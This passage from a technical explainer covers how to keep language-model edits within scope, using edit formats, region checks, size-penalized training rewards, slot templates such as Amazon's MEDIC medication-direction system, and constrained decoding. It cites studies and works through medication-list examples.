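The edit format determines how much text the model has to write and how a program finds the place to change. Apart from returning the whole file, there are three common options. For the medication list from earlier, they look like this:

```
Search-and-replace
  find:    1. Amoxicillin 500 mg: take 1 tablet twice daily for 7 days
  replace: 1. Amoxicillin 500 mg: take 1 tablet twice daily for 10 days

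Unified diff
  @@ -1,2 +1,2 @@
  -1. Amoxicillin 500 mg: take 1 tablet twice daily for 7 days
  +1. Amoxicillin 500 mg: take 1 tablet twice daily for 10 days
   2. Omeprazole 20 mg: take 1 capsule once daily for 7 days

Line-addressed edit
  line 1:  1. Amoxicillin 500 mg: take 1 tablet twice daily for 10 days
```

In the unified diff, the numbers after @@ show where the change starts and how many lines it covers. A minus marks a line to remove and a plus marks a line to add. The unmarked line is context, which helps the program find the right place.

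| Format | How a program applies it | How it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Whole file | Replaces the old file with the model's output | A copying error anywhere in the file, or a placeholder where text should be |
| Search-and-replace | Finds the quoted text and swaps in the new text | No match if the model misquotes the text, several matches if the quote is too short |
| Unified diff | Finds the place by line number, context or both, then removes and adds lines | Wrong line numbers, or context that doesn't match the file |
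| Line-addressed edit | Replaces the lines with the given numbers | Wrong or outdated numbers, so the edit lands on other lines |

Some of these failures are much safer than others. If a search finds no match, the file stays unchanged, and the program can report the problem and let the model try again. If it finds several matches, as it would for "for 7 days" in the medication list, the program can refuse the edit and ask for a longer quote. If the program took the first match instead, it would change the amoxicillin entry even when the request was about omeprazole.

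An edit with the wrong line number often succeeds without an error. Suppose one edit adds a heading above the list and the next edit replaces line 2, which used to be omeprazole. Line 2 is now amoxicillin, so the program overwrites the wrong medicine. The program can avoid this by counting lines in the original file or by applying the edits from the bottom up. It can also have the model quote the line it expects to replace, and refuse the edit if the actual line is different.

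*Copy-as-Decode* (Liu, 2026) tested how small errors in line numbers affect edits. It used 482 edits whose correct result was known, each written as a list of line ranges to copy and new text to insert. With the right ranges, every file came out correctly. Randomly moving the ends of the ranges by up to one line reduced this to 15%. With the same edits in search-and-replace form, between 81% and 94% of the files came out correctly, depending on the collection, and the failures came from ambiguous search text. No model was involved, so these are weaknesses of the formats, and a model's own mistakes would add to them.

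Cheng and colleagues tested formats with models writing the edits. They trained Qwen2.5-Coder-7B separately on each format and averaged the pass rates on five sets of Python editing tasks:

| Format | Average pass rate |
|---|---|
| Whole functions, located by their content | 57.3% |
| Whole file | 57.1% |
| Smaller blocks such as loops, located by their content | 56.0% |
| Changed lines with at least three lines of context, located by content | 54.4% |
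| Changed lines with the shortest unique context, located by content | 45.7% |
| Unified diff, with line numbers shown in the input | 37.7% |
| Unified diff, without line numbers in the input | 33.2% |
| Unified diff without context, with line numbers shown in the input | 31.1% |
| Unified diff without context or line numbers in the input | 14.1% |

The diffs that relied on line numbers did worst, even when the model could see the numbers. Almost all of them applied without an error, because the researchers' tool skipped the usual check that the surrounding lines match the file. Static analysis then found a lot of damaged code. The diffs that located changes by content failed more visibly, mostly because the quoted lines occurred more than once in the file.

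The table also shows that short fragments were harder for the model to write correctly than whole functions. But a model that rewrites a whole function can damage anything in it, and tests catch only part of that damage. The format with the best pass rate therefore exposes more protected content than a one-line replacement does.

These were small models and mostly short functions, so the ranking may not hold for a frontier model and a long file. Earlier results from Aider, an open-source coding assistant, show how much the ranking can depend on the model. Aider's *GPT code editing benchmarks* found whole-file output to be the most reliable format for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. *Unified diffs make GPT-4 Turbo 3X less lazy* later used a different test, designed to catch models that write a comment in place of the required code. GPT-4 Turbo's score rose from 20% with search-and-replace to 61% with a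 form of unified diff, and the number of tasks with such comments fell from twelve to four. This diff format located changes by content instead of line number, so the result doesn't contradict the low scores above.

Smaller edits can also save tokens. Aider's *Editing format* explains that the whole-file format is the easiest for a model to use, but it takes many more tokens and limits how large a file can be. On 80 tasks with more than 300 tokens of code, Cheng and colleagues' whole-file model wrote 648 tokens on average and passed 39.8% of the tests, while the function-level model wrote 547 and passed 40.8%. They also trained a model to choose the shorter of the two formats for each edit, and it averaged 482 tokens with almost the same pass rate.

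Search-and-replace on complete units is a reasonable default for most files, with a program that rejects any edit whose search text does not match exactly once. Whole-file output is still sensible for short files, especially if a program compares the result with the original.

### Refusing changes outside the region

A program can enforce the region in two ways. It can give the model only the region and put the answer back between the untouched parts of the file:

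```
original:  before + old region + after
result:    before + new region + after
```

The program itself copies "before" and "after", so the model cannot change them. The program should still check the form of the model's answer. A model asked to return entry 1 might also return entry 2, which would leave the medication list with two omeprazole entries. To prevent this, the program could require exactly one entry, numbered 1.

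The other way is to let the model edit the whole file, then have a program check for changes outside the region by comparing the result with the original. This suits agents that work with their own tools and don't return a single piece of text. If the program finds an outside change, it can reject the whole edit or undo only that change. Rejecting is safer, because if the model renamed a variable both inside and outside the region, undoing only the outside part would break the code.

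Liu's method prevents copying errors even when most of the file is open to editing. The model writes only new text and instructions to copy ranges of lines, and a program does the copying. In his test edits, 74–98% of the correct output could be copied, depending on the collection. The model can still lose content by choosing a range that is too short, and choosing ranges proved hard. After training on a few hundred examples, a 1.5-billion-parameter model produced exactly the right file for only 12–17% of the Python bug fixes it hadn't seen, up from none before training. So far the method works in principle but isn't ready for use.

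Enforcing the edit region keeps the text outside it unchanged, but an edit inside the region can still change what that text means. If a contract defines "business day" in one clause, changing the definition alters every deadline that uses the term, even though the other clauses stay identical. In code, changing what a function accepts, returns or does can break every program that calls it. In both cases, comparing the file before and after the edit would show only a small change in the permitted place.

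### Training a model to edit less

Training changes what the model does by default, so you don't need an instruction in every request. It only makes sense for teams that can train a model and have enough edits of one kind.

The common way to train coding models further is reinforcement learning. The model writes several answers to a problem, a program scores them, and training makes the high-scoring answers more likely. If the score depends only on whether the tests pass, a large rewrite that passes scores as high as a one-token fix. Ke and colleagues found that this scoring makes over-editing worse. On Verilog, training on tests alone raised a 7-billion-parameter model's pass rate from 57.4% to 68.4%, but the share of repairs that both passed and were no larger than the reference repair fell from 36.7% to 8.5%.

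Zhan and colleagues report the same problem, with less clear-cut results. During training on tests alone, the average edit on the training problems grew from 3.9 to 8.3 lines. On new problems, the 4-billion and 9-billion-parameter models edited slightly fewer lines after training. But precision fell at all three model sizes they tried, and the models left fewer correct programs unchanged.

One solution is to make the score depend on edit size. Zhu and colleagues used this reward for a repair M:

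- r(M) = 0.1 − E(M) if it passes the tests
- r(M) = −0.2 if it fails or isn't valid code.

In the earlier toy case, the one-token fix has no excess and earns 0.1. The 60-token rewrite earns 0.1 − 0.392 = −0.292, which is less than a failed repair earns. Any working repair with an excess above 0.3 scores below a failed one. This harsh rule is defensible only because every training problem had a small repair. If some edits needed a large change, it would teach the model to avoid large changes even when they were necessary.

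Zhu and colleagues compared reinforcement learning with three ways of training Qwen3-4B on fixed examples. Ordinary fine-tuning used the known minimal repairs, rejection-sampled fine-tuning used the smallest working repairs among several candidates, and preference training used pairs of a small and a large working repair. The researchers tested each version on the types of bug it had trained on, on 20 new types, and on LiveCodeBench, a general coding test on which the model had scored 32.6% before training.

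| Training method | Pass rate, familiar bugs | Pass rate, new bugs | Excess, new bugs | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 93.2% | 45.8% | −0.008 | 17.7% |
| Rejection-sampled fine-tuning | 78.2% | 78.0% | 0.107 | 25.7% |
| Preference training | 75.2% | 78.7% | 0.092 | 28.0% |
| Reinforcement learning | 80.2% | 78.2% | 0.050 | 33.2% |

Ordinary fine-tuning did very well on familiar bugs but failed on more than half of the new ones. Its tiny amount of excess editing is misleading, because excess was measured only on repairs that passed. The model had apparently learned to reverse particular kinds of corruption and had lost some of its general coding ability. Reinforcement learning had about the same pass rate on new bugs as the two remaining methods, made the smallest edits of the three and did not lower the general coding score.

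The last test used single-method Java bugs from Defects4J, a collection of bugs from real projects. Java hadn't been part of this training. The 4-billion-parameter model's excess fell from 0.114 to 0.060, and its pass rate from 7.4% to 7.0%. The 14-billion-parameter model's excess fell from 0.105 to 0.074, and its pass rate from 14.9% to 14.5%. The preference for small edits carried over to Java, but the models fixed too few bugs for the test to show much about practical use.

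Fine-tuning may work better if the training data shows what to keep. In *PAFT*, Yang, Cai and colleagues (2026) compare each faulty program with its repair and mark the tokens that should stay the same. On Defects4J, their version of DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B fixed 10.1% of bugs, compared with 5.9% for one trained with an earlier method, and the median edit distance fell from 61 to 42.

Researchers disagree about whether penalizing larger edits makes repairs less likely to be correct. Ke and colleagues give a failed repair a reward of 0 and a working one a reward of 1 minus a penalty, which grows with the repair's size relative to the other working repairs of the same bug. They apply the penalty only when enough of the model's attempts at that bug succeed. In their Verilog test, the model trained this way had a pass rate of 68.7%, slightly higher than with training on tests alone, and nearly all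 of its working repairs were no larger than the reference repair.

Zhan and colleagues argue against rewarding small edits because size has little to do with whether a repair works. In their data, the correlation between small edits and passing was only about 0.13. Their method instead rewards the model for passing the tests and for edited lines that tests have shown to be necessary. With the 9-billion-parameter model, it passed 62.5% of the tasks and edited 3.0 lines on average. Ke and colleagues' size penalty passed 59.3% with 3.5 lines, and training on tests alone passed 63.9% with 11.9 lines. The size penalty doesn't always lower the pass rate, though. With the 27-billion-parameter model, it passed slightly more tasks than training on tests alone (77.3% against 76.3%).

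Someone who can't train their main model may still get a small benefit from giving it the reasoning of a second model that they can train. When Zhan and colleagues gave GPT-5.6 Sol the reasoning that their trained 9-billion-parameter model had written about each bug, GPT-5.6 Sol's precision rose from 61.5% to 66.1% and its pass rate from 86.1% to 87.3%. The method requires running both models for every edit.

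### When the scope is too small

A scope that leaves out dependent content causes missed targets, and many OfficeEditBench edits involve such content. An edit format can also be too narrow. *SWE-Tester* (2026) points out that some formats only let a model insert or replace functions, so it can't add an import or change a global constant. A correct new function will fail if it needs a new import.

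Pressure to edit less can also leave bugs unfixed inside the scope. In *Precise Debugging Benchmark*, 31.4% of the failed repairs that contained correct edits had a precision of 100%, meaning that every line the model changed was necessary but some bugs remained. Zhan and colleagues found a related trade-off when they varied their reward. Adding a bonus for precision alone gave a pass rate of 52.3%, with 69.0% of edited lines necessary. A bonus for fixing every bug gave a higher pass rate, 57.2%, but only 52.2% of edited lines were necessary.

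The experiments in favour of small edits provide little evidence about this problem. Zhu and colleagues' repairs fit in one or two lines. *Precise Debugging Benchmark* includes bugs of several lines in large files, but its designers tried to keep the bugs independent, so that fixing one wouldn't change how the others had to be fixed. The finding that a preservation instruction raises pass rates therefore applies to local repairs, and may not hold when one change requires others.

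The system should unlock the target and whatever has to change with it, as several small regions rather than one region around the passage named in the request. If the medication record also lists a quantity to dispense, the scope for the amoxicillin edit contains the duration and the quantity, while omeprazole and metformin stay locked. The scope is still small, although its parts may be far apart.

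Unlocking the places that depend on an edit works well when a program can find them. A spreadsheet formula names the cells it uses, and a code analyser can list the places that call a function. Ordinary prose has no record of these links, and a search for "7 days" will miss a sentence that says "about a week". Unlocking every dependency can also remove most of the protection, as when 200 places call a function and only a few may need to change. It then makes more sense to keep them locked and have the model request access to particular places, which a user or a program can grant or refuse. The edit may be refused, but a refusal with a reason is easier to deal with than an incomplete edit that looks finished.

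These methods don't catch a wrong value in the right place. An edit that writes 14 days instead of 10 has an excess distance of zero, and a comparison with the original shows one changed line. Small edits are easier to review, but Zhan and colleagues warn that they may also make subtle errors harder to spot. A reviewer who sees a single plausible change has little reason to check it closely, so someone still has to compare the new value with the request.

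## Fixed text with blanks for the model to fill

A template also protects text inside the edit region, because a program keeps the wording fixed and the model fills only the blanks. Templates suit text that has much the same form every time, such as prescriptions.

### Filling a template step by step

The designer starts with examples of the text and separates what stays the same from what varies. In the medication list from earlier, the first two entries follow this pattern:

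```
[number]. [medicine] [strength] mg: take [dose] [form] [frequency] for [duration] days
```

The metformin entry has no duration, so "for [duration] days" has to be an optional phrase. When the duration is missing, the program also has to distinguish between a medicine the patient should keep taking and one for which nobody recorded when to stop.

The designer then gives each slot a type and a set of allowed values:

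| Slot | Allowed values |
|---|---|
| Medicine | A name in the drug catalog |
| Strength | A strength in which that medicine is sold |
| Dose | A number from 0.5 to 4, or "unclear" |
| Frequency | An entry from a fixed list, or "unclear" |
| Duration | A whole number from 1 to 90, "no end date" or "unclear" |

Next, the model reads the source and fills the slots. In an edit, it should fill only the slots that the request changes, since the program can copy the others from the old entry. Suppose the doctor's note reads "Continue amoxicillin for 10 days in total". The model returns this:

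```
entry:     1
duration:  10
evidence:  "amoxicillin for 10 days in total"
```

The program checks that 10 is an allowed value, that the quoted words occur in the note, and that they contain that number. It then assembles the entry from the template, the new duration and the old values. If a slot is empty or unclear, or fails a check, the program leaves the file unchanged and asks a person.

The wording of the note affects how well this works. If the doctor writes "another three days", the new total of 10 doesn't appear in the note, so it is safer for the model to return "add 3" and for the program to do the addition.

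The model can no longer alter the fixed text or the values that the program copies, but it can still choose entry 2 or write 14 days by mistake. The evidence check catches the 14 if the quoted sentence gives 10, but not if the model quotes a sentence that gives 14 days for a different medicine. If the doctor also wants the patient to take the tablets with food, the template has no blank for that instruction.

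Copying the fixed text can improve the output as a whole. Ragsdale and Boppana (2026), in *Template Gap Reconstruction for Shell Output Simulation with Small Language Models*, trained five small models to imitate command-line output. When the best-fitting template covered 50–75% of the correct output, filling its gaps gave an average similarity of 0.879 to that output, compared with 0.742 when the models wrote everything. Part of this gain is automatic, since the models don't have to predict copied text. For outputs with the longest gaps, the templates gave no advantage (0.772 against 0.790), even though the researchers had used the correct answers to pick the best template. Templates are therefore much less useful when a slot holds a paragraph than when it holds a number.

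### Letting the model leave a slot empty

A form can cause errors if it has no way to record that the answer is missing. Usman (2026), in *PhantomFill*, gave 13 models a social media post that showed how many replies it had but none of their text, and asked what people thought of it. In ordinary prose, GPT-5.5 made up an answer in 2% of 40 trials. When it had to fill in a required field for the public's mood, it made up an answer in all 40. When the field allowed "insufficient evidence" as a value, it never made one up.

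The type of slot also affected the result. In a second test, GPT-5.5 filled in forms about support calls that nobody had transcribed. It invented the customer's mood in all 20 trials, because that slot accepted only values from a list. The slot for a customer quote accepted any text, and there it wrote that no quote was available.

Adding an "unclear" value takes little work, but some models often don't use it. The nine open-weight models in the first test still invented answers in 60–100% of trials when they could have reported insufficient evidence, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so in 90%. Usman worked alone and used synthetic inputs, none of them medical, so these rates may not apply to prescriptions. Anyone building a template can run a similar test by removing the answer from some of their own source documents and counting how often the model invents one.

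### MEDIC, a system for medication directions

Amazon Pharmacy has tried slots in practice. Doctors often write directions in shorthand, so a technician retypes them in standard wording and a pharmacist checks the result. If the pharmacist finds an error and sends the prescription back, the pharmacy records a near-miss. *Large language models for preventing medication direction errors in online pharmacies* (Pais, Liu and colleagues, 2024) describes MEDIC, a system that suggests the standard wording to the technician.

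The researchers first tried ordinary language models, which made more errors on Amazon's prescriptions than the rule-based methods pharmacies already used, according to Stanford Graduate School of Business. Mohsen Bayati, one of the researchers, explains that training barely penalizes a model for a small slip such as changing "weekly" to "daily".

MEDIC divides the work into three stages. Suppose a prescriber writes "1 tab daily for pain":

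1. Hand-written rules expand the abbreviations and correct typing errors, which gives "1 tablet daily for pain".
2. A language model labels the parts: "1 tablet" is the dose, "daily" the frequency and "for pain" additional information.
3. A program looks up the medicine in a catalog, adds the missing verb and route, and puts the parts in a fixed order: "Take 1 tablet by mouth daily for pain".

The second stage uses DistilBERT, a small model that only labels words already in a text. It can mislabel or miss a word, but it can't produce a dose that the text doesn't contain, whereas a chatbot filling in a form could.

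To train it, pharmacy specialists labeled the components of 1,000 real directions. The researchers then recombined the pieces into 10,000 synthetic directions. They scored the model with F1, which combines precision P (the share of extracted items that are right) and recall R (the share of the items in the text that the model finds):

F1 = 2PR / (P + R).

F1 was about 0.70 with only the 1,000 real directions and rose above 0.99 with the synthetic ones. In the second case, the model mislabeled only six of 160,484 components. But the test directions were also synthetic, built from the same patterns and word lists, so this score is weak evidence of how well the model reads a real doctor's shorthand.

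Before MEDIC shows a suggestion, it applies five rules, which the paper calls guardrails. It makes no suggestion if

- an extracted value conflicts with the catalog, such as "apply" for a tablet
- the model extracted two or more values for one component
- there is a dose but no verb, for medicines that need one
- there is no frequency
- the medicine is a tablet or capsule and there is no dose.

The second rule stops most directions like "one tablet in the morning and two before bedtime", which need a more complicated template. The study left out directions of this form, which make up fewer than 2% of Amazon's directions but carry a higher risk of error.

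### How much of the benefit came from the guardrails

Pais and colleagues compared MEDIC with two systems that write the whole direction freely. One was T5, an older model that they trained on 1.5 million pairs of original and corrected directions, and the other was Claude 2.1, prompted with up to ten examples. Reviewers read the suggestions for 1,200 prescriptions and counted the errors that would have caused a near-miss if a technician had accepted them. Amazon kept the error rates confidential, so the paper gives only ratios. T5 made 1.51 times as many of these errors as MEDIC (95% confidence interval 1.03–2.31), and the best version of Claude made 4.38 times as many (3.13–6.64).

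The comparison is somewhat unfair to Claude, because MEDIC could look up each medicine in its catalog, while Claude's prompt contained no information about the medicine. In a smaller test, adding the catalog information improved the output of Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini. Still, some of Claude's errors were dangerous, such as an extra insulin dose at bedtime.

MEDIC made suggestions for about 80% of the prescriptions, and on those T5 made 0.58 times as many errors as MEDIC. T5 made more errors overall because it also wrote directions for the remaining 20%, which produced about 60% of its errors (0.93 / 1.51). Its confidence scores were also high on those prescriptions, so they did not help identify the errors.

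MEDIC's advantage over T5 therefore came from declining the difficult cases, while T5 was better at writing the easier ones. The 0.58 is roughly the result to expect if T5 wrote the suggestions and MEDIC's guardrails decided which ones to show. Few organizations have 1.5 million corrected examples, though, and the guardrails can't run without the extracted components. The count also treats a declined prescription as free of errors, but a technician then has to type the direction and may get it wrong.

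MEDIC can also use the same components to check a person's typing. It extracts them from the doctor's direction and the technician's version, then compares the two slot by slot. It flagged 95.1% of 795 old directions with known errors. The test included no correct directions, so it doesn't give a false-alarm rate. According to the paper, the flagging performed differently in live use, but no figure is published.

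### What happened in the pharmacy

Amazon then replaced its existing suggestion system, a mixture of rules and machine learning, with MEDIC for a trial period. Near-misses involving directions fell by 33% (26–40%). Technicians accepted 28.5% more of the suggestions and edited 44.3% fewer of those they accepted. A summary of the paper on AHRQ PSNet, a US government patient-safety site, gives the reduction in near-misses as 3%. This is apparently a typing error, since the paper reports 33% throughout, as does Stanford University (2025).

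This was a before-and-after comparison, so other changes in the pharmacy during the trial may have contributed. Near-misses also count only the errors that pharmacists catch. If neater wording made errors harder to notice, near-misses would fall without patients being any safer. There is no evidence that this happened, but the study didn't measure errors that reached patients. Westbrook, Wabe and Raban (2024), in *Using AI to improve medication safety*, argue that reducing those errors will take more than translating prescriptions into plain English.

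All the models in the study are now old, and later research has mostly addressed other questions. In *Large Language Model–Generated Patient Instructions for Prescriptions in Primary Health Care* (2026), 62 health professionals rated instructions from ChatGPT-4.0 and Llama 3.1 in test scenarios. The paper doesn't show whether slots reduce errors in a working pharmacy.

Small labeling models like MEDIC's are still competitive with larger models that have no special training. In *Fine-Grained Japanese Clinical Named Entity Recognition*, Han, Yagahara and colleagues (2026) had models extract 113 kinds of information from medical case reports. Two trained labeling models reached an F1 of about 0.84, while the best of nine open-weight language models reached 0.34 from instructions alone. After training on the same 1,672 sentences, the eight larger language models scored 0.88–0.91. Someone building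 MEDIC today could probably get better extraction from a newer model, but would still need labeled examples. The output limit also needs to be high enough, since a limit of 900 tokens cut some lists short and lowered F1 by 0.05–0.09.

Some extraction needs no language model. In *Approaches for extracting daily dosage from free-text prescription signatures in heart failure* (2025), hand-written text patterns scored high at finding the daily dose. A language model also scored high, but it produced false positives.

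### When the text doesn't fit the template

A template can express only what its designer anticipated. *SafeDischarge* (Reyes, 2026), an MIT master's thesis, measured how often real instructions for patients going home after heart bypass surgery went beyond that. Most sentences in these instructions are standard, such as "No lifting more than 10 pounds for 10 weeks", so they can be fixed text.

In the finished system, a language model fills six slots from the patient's record, covering a special wound dressing, shoulder exercises, diuretics (medicines that remove excess fluid) and the blood thinner Coumadin. For each slot, the model gives a value, a confidence level and quotations from the record. A program checks that the quotations appear in the record. It leaves the slot blank if the confidence is low or medium, and it won't produce the final instructions until a clinician has filled in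 every blank. Requiring the clinician to fill in the blanks is better than forcing the model to answer, because the clinician can look for the missing information.

To test how well an earlier version of the template covered real instructions, Reyes had a model rewrite 3,648 sets of instructions in the standard form and check whether the meaning had changed. 46% of the sets failed the check. Reyes read 265 of these failures and found that only 25% contained something the template couldn't express. Most of the others were mistakes by the checking model, which had miscopied text or objected to trivial differences such as "one month" and "approximately one month". If those 265 were typical, and the model was right about the sets it passed, the template was too narrow for about 12% of the sets (0.46 × 0.25).

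The content that didn't fit the template was often important. Of the 100 such sentences Reyes found, 60 were about medicines, including diuretics, blood thinners and insulin. A system that left them out would produce a document that looked tidy but was dangerously incomplete. A template therefore needs a way to report leftover content, such as a list of source sentences not used in any slot.

Reyes added slots for the most common of these topics, but a slot is useful only if the model fills it for the right patients. The table compares the model's decisions with what the hospital's clinicians originally wrote, for 300–391 patients per topic.

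| Instruction | Patients whose clinician included it | Of these, found by the model | Other patients for whom the model included it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wound dressing | 15 | 15 | 142 |
| Shoulder exercises | 50 | 50 | 81 |
| Coumadin | 8 | 6 | 32 |
| Diuretics | 5 | 5 | 356 |

The model missed very little, partly because it included instructions far too often. It added the diuretics instruction for 356 of the 386 patients whose clinicians had left it out. A clinician who has to reject nearly every suggestion will soon stop reading them carefully. Reyes suggests removing the diuretics topic. Some of the extra instructions may have been reasonable, since the original documents were inconsistent, but no clinician reviewed the system's output.

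Reyes also tried to extend the method to complete discharge summaries, which describe the whole hospital stay. Most of the text ended up in a slot for narrative sentences. Such a slot accepts anything, so it offers no more protection than letting the model write freely.

### How many slots to show the model

When a form has many slots, a system can show the model all of them or only those that seem relevant. Karim and Uzuner (2026), in *MasonNLP at MEDIQA-SYNUR 2026*, compared the two approaches on a 193-slot form for nurses' spoken observations. The slots include oxygen saturation and mobility, and most accept only values from a list. The model returned a slot number and a value. A program then removed unknown slots, checked the values against the form and added the slot names.

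For the shorter version, a program chose slots that matched words in the transcript, occurred in similar transcripts or were common overall. The researchers also tested both versions with and without solved examples. The table shows F1 as a percentage.

| Model | All slots | Selected slots |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Scout, no examples | 61.3 | 68.9 |
| Llama 4 Scout, with examples | 72.5 | 73.2 |
| GPT-5.2, no examples | 77.3 | 76.1 |
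| GPT-5.2, with examples | 80.3 | 77.4 |

The smaller model did better with fewer slots, while GPT-5.2 did better with all of them. Karim and Uzuner suggest that GPT-5.2 treated the short list as a checklist and recorded things with too little evidence. That fits the results without examples, where the short list raised its recall from 73.2% to 83.6% but lowered its precision from 82.0% to 69.8%. With examples, however, recall fell from 82.0% to 73.5% and precision rose. The checklist explanation doesn't account for this, and the cause is unclear.

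Some of the differences are also small, so the choice is worth testing on the model and form being used. Solved examples were a more reliable way to improve results, because they helped both models with either version of the form. Having GPT-5.2 review its own answers added only 0.1 points.

### Wrong values that fit the slot

The best version of Karim and Uzuner's system still made 608 incorrect entries in 199 transcripts. In 498 of them, it filled a slot that the reference answer had left empty. The 498 figure is too high, because 159 of the incorrect entries came from a mismatch in numbering, such as "3" instead of "03". In the remaining 110 incorrect entries, the system chose the right slot but gave a wrong value, although the program had already checked each value against the form. These were about 5% of the entries in correctly chosen slots (110 / 2,346).

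Enforcing the form more strictly doesn't make the values more accurate. When Han and colleagues blocked invalid output during generation, the F1 scores of seven untrained models rose or fell by at most 0.014.

A wrong value can be dangerous even when it is a valid entry for the blank. Patients may take methotrexate, a drug that suppresses the immune system, once a week, and Pais and colleagues warn that taking the same dose daily can be fatal. "Once weekly" and "once daily" are both valid entries in a frequency blank, so to catch the mistake, a program has to compare the entry with the doctor's original direction or apply a rule specific to methotrexate.

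## Blocking invalid output while the model writes

Constrained decoding enforces the rules while the model is writing, rather than checking a slot or record after the model has finished it. At each step, it blocks any token that would make a valid output impossible. This guarantees that a finished output has a valid form. Its effect on the accuracy of the content depends on the model, the rules and the task, and two studies of the same method reached opposite conclusions.

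### Checking one token at a time

Mündler, He and colleagues (2025), in *Type-Constrained Code Generation with Language Models*, describe the procedure as a loop:

1. The program draws a next token from the model's probabilities.
2. The program tests whether the text so far, with this token added, could still be completed into valid output.
3. If it could, the program adds the token and the model moves on. If not, the program sets the token's probability to zero, rescales the others so that they sum to one, and draws again.
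4. The program lets the model end the output only when the text is complete and valid.

With the smallest model Mündler and colleagues tested, the first token drawn passed in 99.4% of cases, so the program rarely had to draw another. Many other implementations test the whole vocabulary at each step and exclude the invalid tokens before drawing. This method gives the same probabilities but takes far longer when each test is slow. In their experiments, it exceeded the five-minute limit on every problem.

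The test in step 2 has to work on unfinished text. If L is the set of valid outputs, the program needs to know whether the text s belongs to

Lᵖ = {s : some continuation s′ makes s + s′ a member of L}.

For example, "1. Amoxicillin 500 mg: take 1" isn't a valid medication entry, but it is the beginning of one. An ordinary compiler only checks whether a whole program is valid, so it would reject almost all unfinished code, including code that is one token away from being correct. Constrained decoding therefore needs a checker that can tell whether unfinished output can still become valid.

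The checker's rules determine what it can block. For records, the rules can come from a schema. For code, they can come from a grammar or a type system. A grammar limits which symbols can follow each other and can require that every bracket closes. A type system also tracks what kind of value each name stands for and what a program can do with it. In one of Mündler and colleagues' examples, the model is writing TypeScript, a version of JavaScript with types. The variable `num` holds a number, and the model has just written `parseInt(num`, although `parseInt` expects text.

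| Next piece of code | Problem | Grammar | Type system |
|---|---|---|---|
| `;` | The bracket is still open | Rejects | Rejects |
| `ber` | Turns `num` into `number`, which no line has declared | Accepts | Rejects |
| `()` | Calls a number as if it were a function | Accepts | Rejects |
| `, 10)` | Passes a number where `parseInt` needs text | Accepts | Rejects |
| `.toString()` | None, since it converts the number to text | Accepts | Accepts |

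Without constraints, the model CodeLlama 34B wrote `, 10)`. In the study, 94% of the compile errors were type errors, so a grammar alone could have prevented very few of them.

### What blocking does to the probabilities

Suppose a slot requires a number. The model gives 60% to a token that isn't allowed, 25% to the right number and 15% to a wrong number that the slot accepts. Blocking removes the 60% and divides the rest by the 40% that remains:

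| Outcome | Without blocking | With blocking |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 25% | 25 / 40 = 62.5% |
| Wrong but valid | 15% | 15 / 40 = 37.5% |
| Invalid | 60% | 0% |

Blocking invalid output makes both the right answer and the wrong one two and a half times as likely. This replaces visible failures with a mixture of correct outputs and silent errors, which are wrong outputs that pass the format check. Letting the model finish, rejecting invalid outputs and trying again would give the same mixture after 2.5 attempts on average. Passing each failure to a person instead would leave only 15 silent errors per 100 outputs.

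Blocking and retrying give different results when an output has several tokens. Suppose a frequency slot accepts only "twice daily" and "every 8 hours", and the doctor wants two doses a day. The model usually writes "every 12 hours", which has the right meaning but isn't accepted. It starts with "every" 90% of the time and "twice" 10%. After "every", it writes "12" 90% of the time and "8" 10%.

The program allows "every" because a valid entry starts that way. It then blocks "12" and leaves only "8", so 90% of the outputs are "every 8 hours", or three doses a day. If the program instead let the model finish and discarded invalid phrases, the model would write "every 8 hours" in 9% of attempts (0.9 × 0.1) and "twice daily" in 10%, so 53% of the accepted outputs would be right (0.10 / 0.19). The simplest solution is to add "every 12 hours" to the list and have a program convert it to "twice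 daily" afterwards.

Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026), in *The Format Tax*, write the two distributions as

- token by token: p(next token | text so far) × 1[the text can still become valid], rescaled at every step
- whole output: p(x) × 1[x is valid], rescaled once.

Sampling exactly from the second distribution is impractical, so researchers have developed ways to approximate it.

In *The Constraint Tax*, Ray (2026) measured silent errors in three models with at most 1.7 billion parameters. The tasks included short arithmetic and logic problems, with answers in JSON, a common text format for structured data. When the prompt only asked for JSON, 61.5% of outputs were valid, with 12.0% giving the right answer and 49.5% a wrong one. When the decoder enforced the schema, all outputs were valid, but only 11.0% were right and 88.9% were wrong. If the invalid outputs had been right as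 often as the valid ones, about 19.5% of all outputs would have been right (12.0 / 61.5). Enforcement therefore seems to have made the answers worse, as well as hiding the failures.

### Enforcing types in code

Mündler and colleagues built a prefix automaton to test unfinished TypeScript. This program reads code character by character and tracks every way the code could still become valid. Each state records the existing variables, their types and the type the current expression must produce. The automaton enters only states that can still lead to a valid program. If a new token leaves no states, the loop blocks it.

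The hard part is deciding whether an unfinished expression can still reach the required type. After `parseInt(num`, the code has a number and needs text. The automaton searches a graph whose nodes are types and whose edges are operations. From a number, `.toString` leads to a function that returns text, and calling that function gives the text, so `.toString()` is a possible continuation. Because operations can be chained forever, the search ignores some complicated types. It therefore sometimes rejects code that would have worked, though it never accepts an expression that can't reach the required type.

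The researchers tested six open-weight models with 2 to 34 billion parameters on short programming problems from the HumanEval and MBPP collections. The models wrote functions from descriptions, translated functions from Python and repaired programs that didn't compile. For writing and translating functions, the constraint reduced compile errors by 75% on HumanEval and 52% on MBPP. The share of programs that passed their tests rose by a relative 3.5% for new functions and 5.0% for translations.

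Repairs improved much more, with 37% more passing on average. The model received the task, the faulty program and the compiler's error message. HumanEval supplied 292 such programs:

| Model | Repairs that still didn't compile | With types enforced | Repairs that passed the tests | With types enforced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 194 | 103 | 11.6% | 20.9% |
| CodeLlama 34B | 153 | 48 | 17.5% | 27.4% |
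| Gemma 2 27B | 45 | 22 | 38.4% | 41.1% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 36 | 13 | 65.4% | 71.2% |

With Gemma 2 2B, 91 more repairs compiled, but only 27 more passed the tests (9.3% of 292). The other 64 now compiled but did the wrong thing. With Qwen2.5 32B, 23 more repairs compiled and 17 more passed, a higher proportion. Enforcing types thus helps most when the model's solution is right but its code contains a type error.

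The constraint raised the median time per problem by 39% on HumanEval and 52% on MBPP. Some programs still failed because the model never finished them. In one case, the constraint stopped CodeLlama 34B from calling `.sort` on a number, so the model wrote `.toString` instead and then kept adding more calls.

### When every program is constrained

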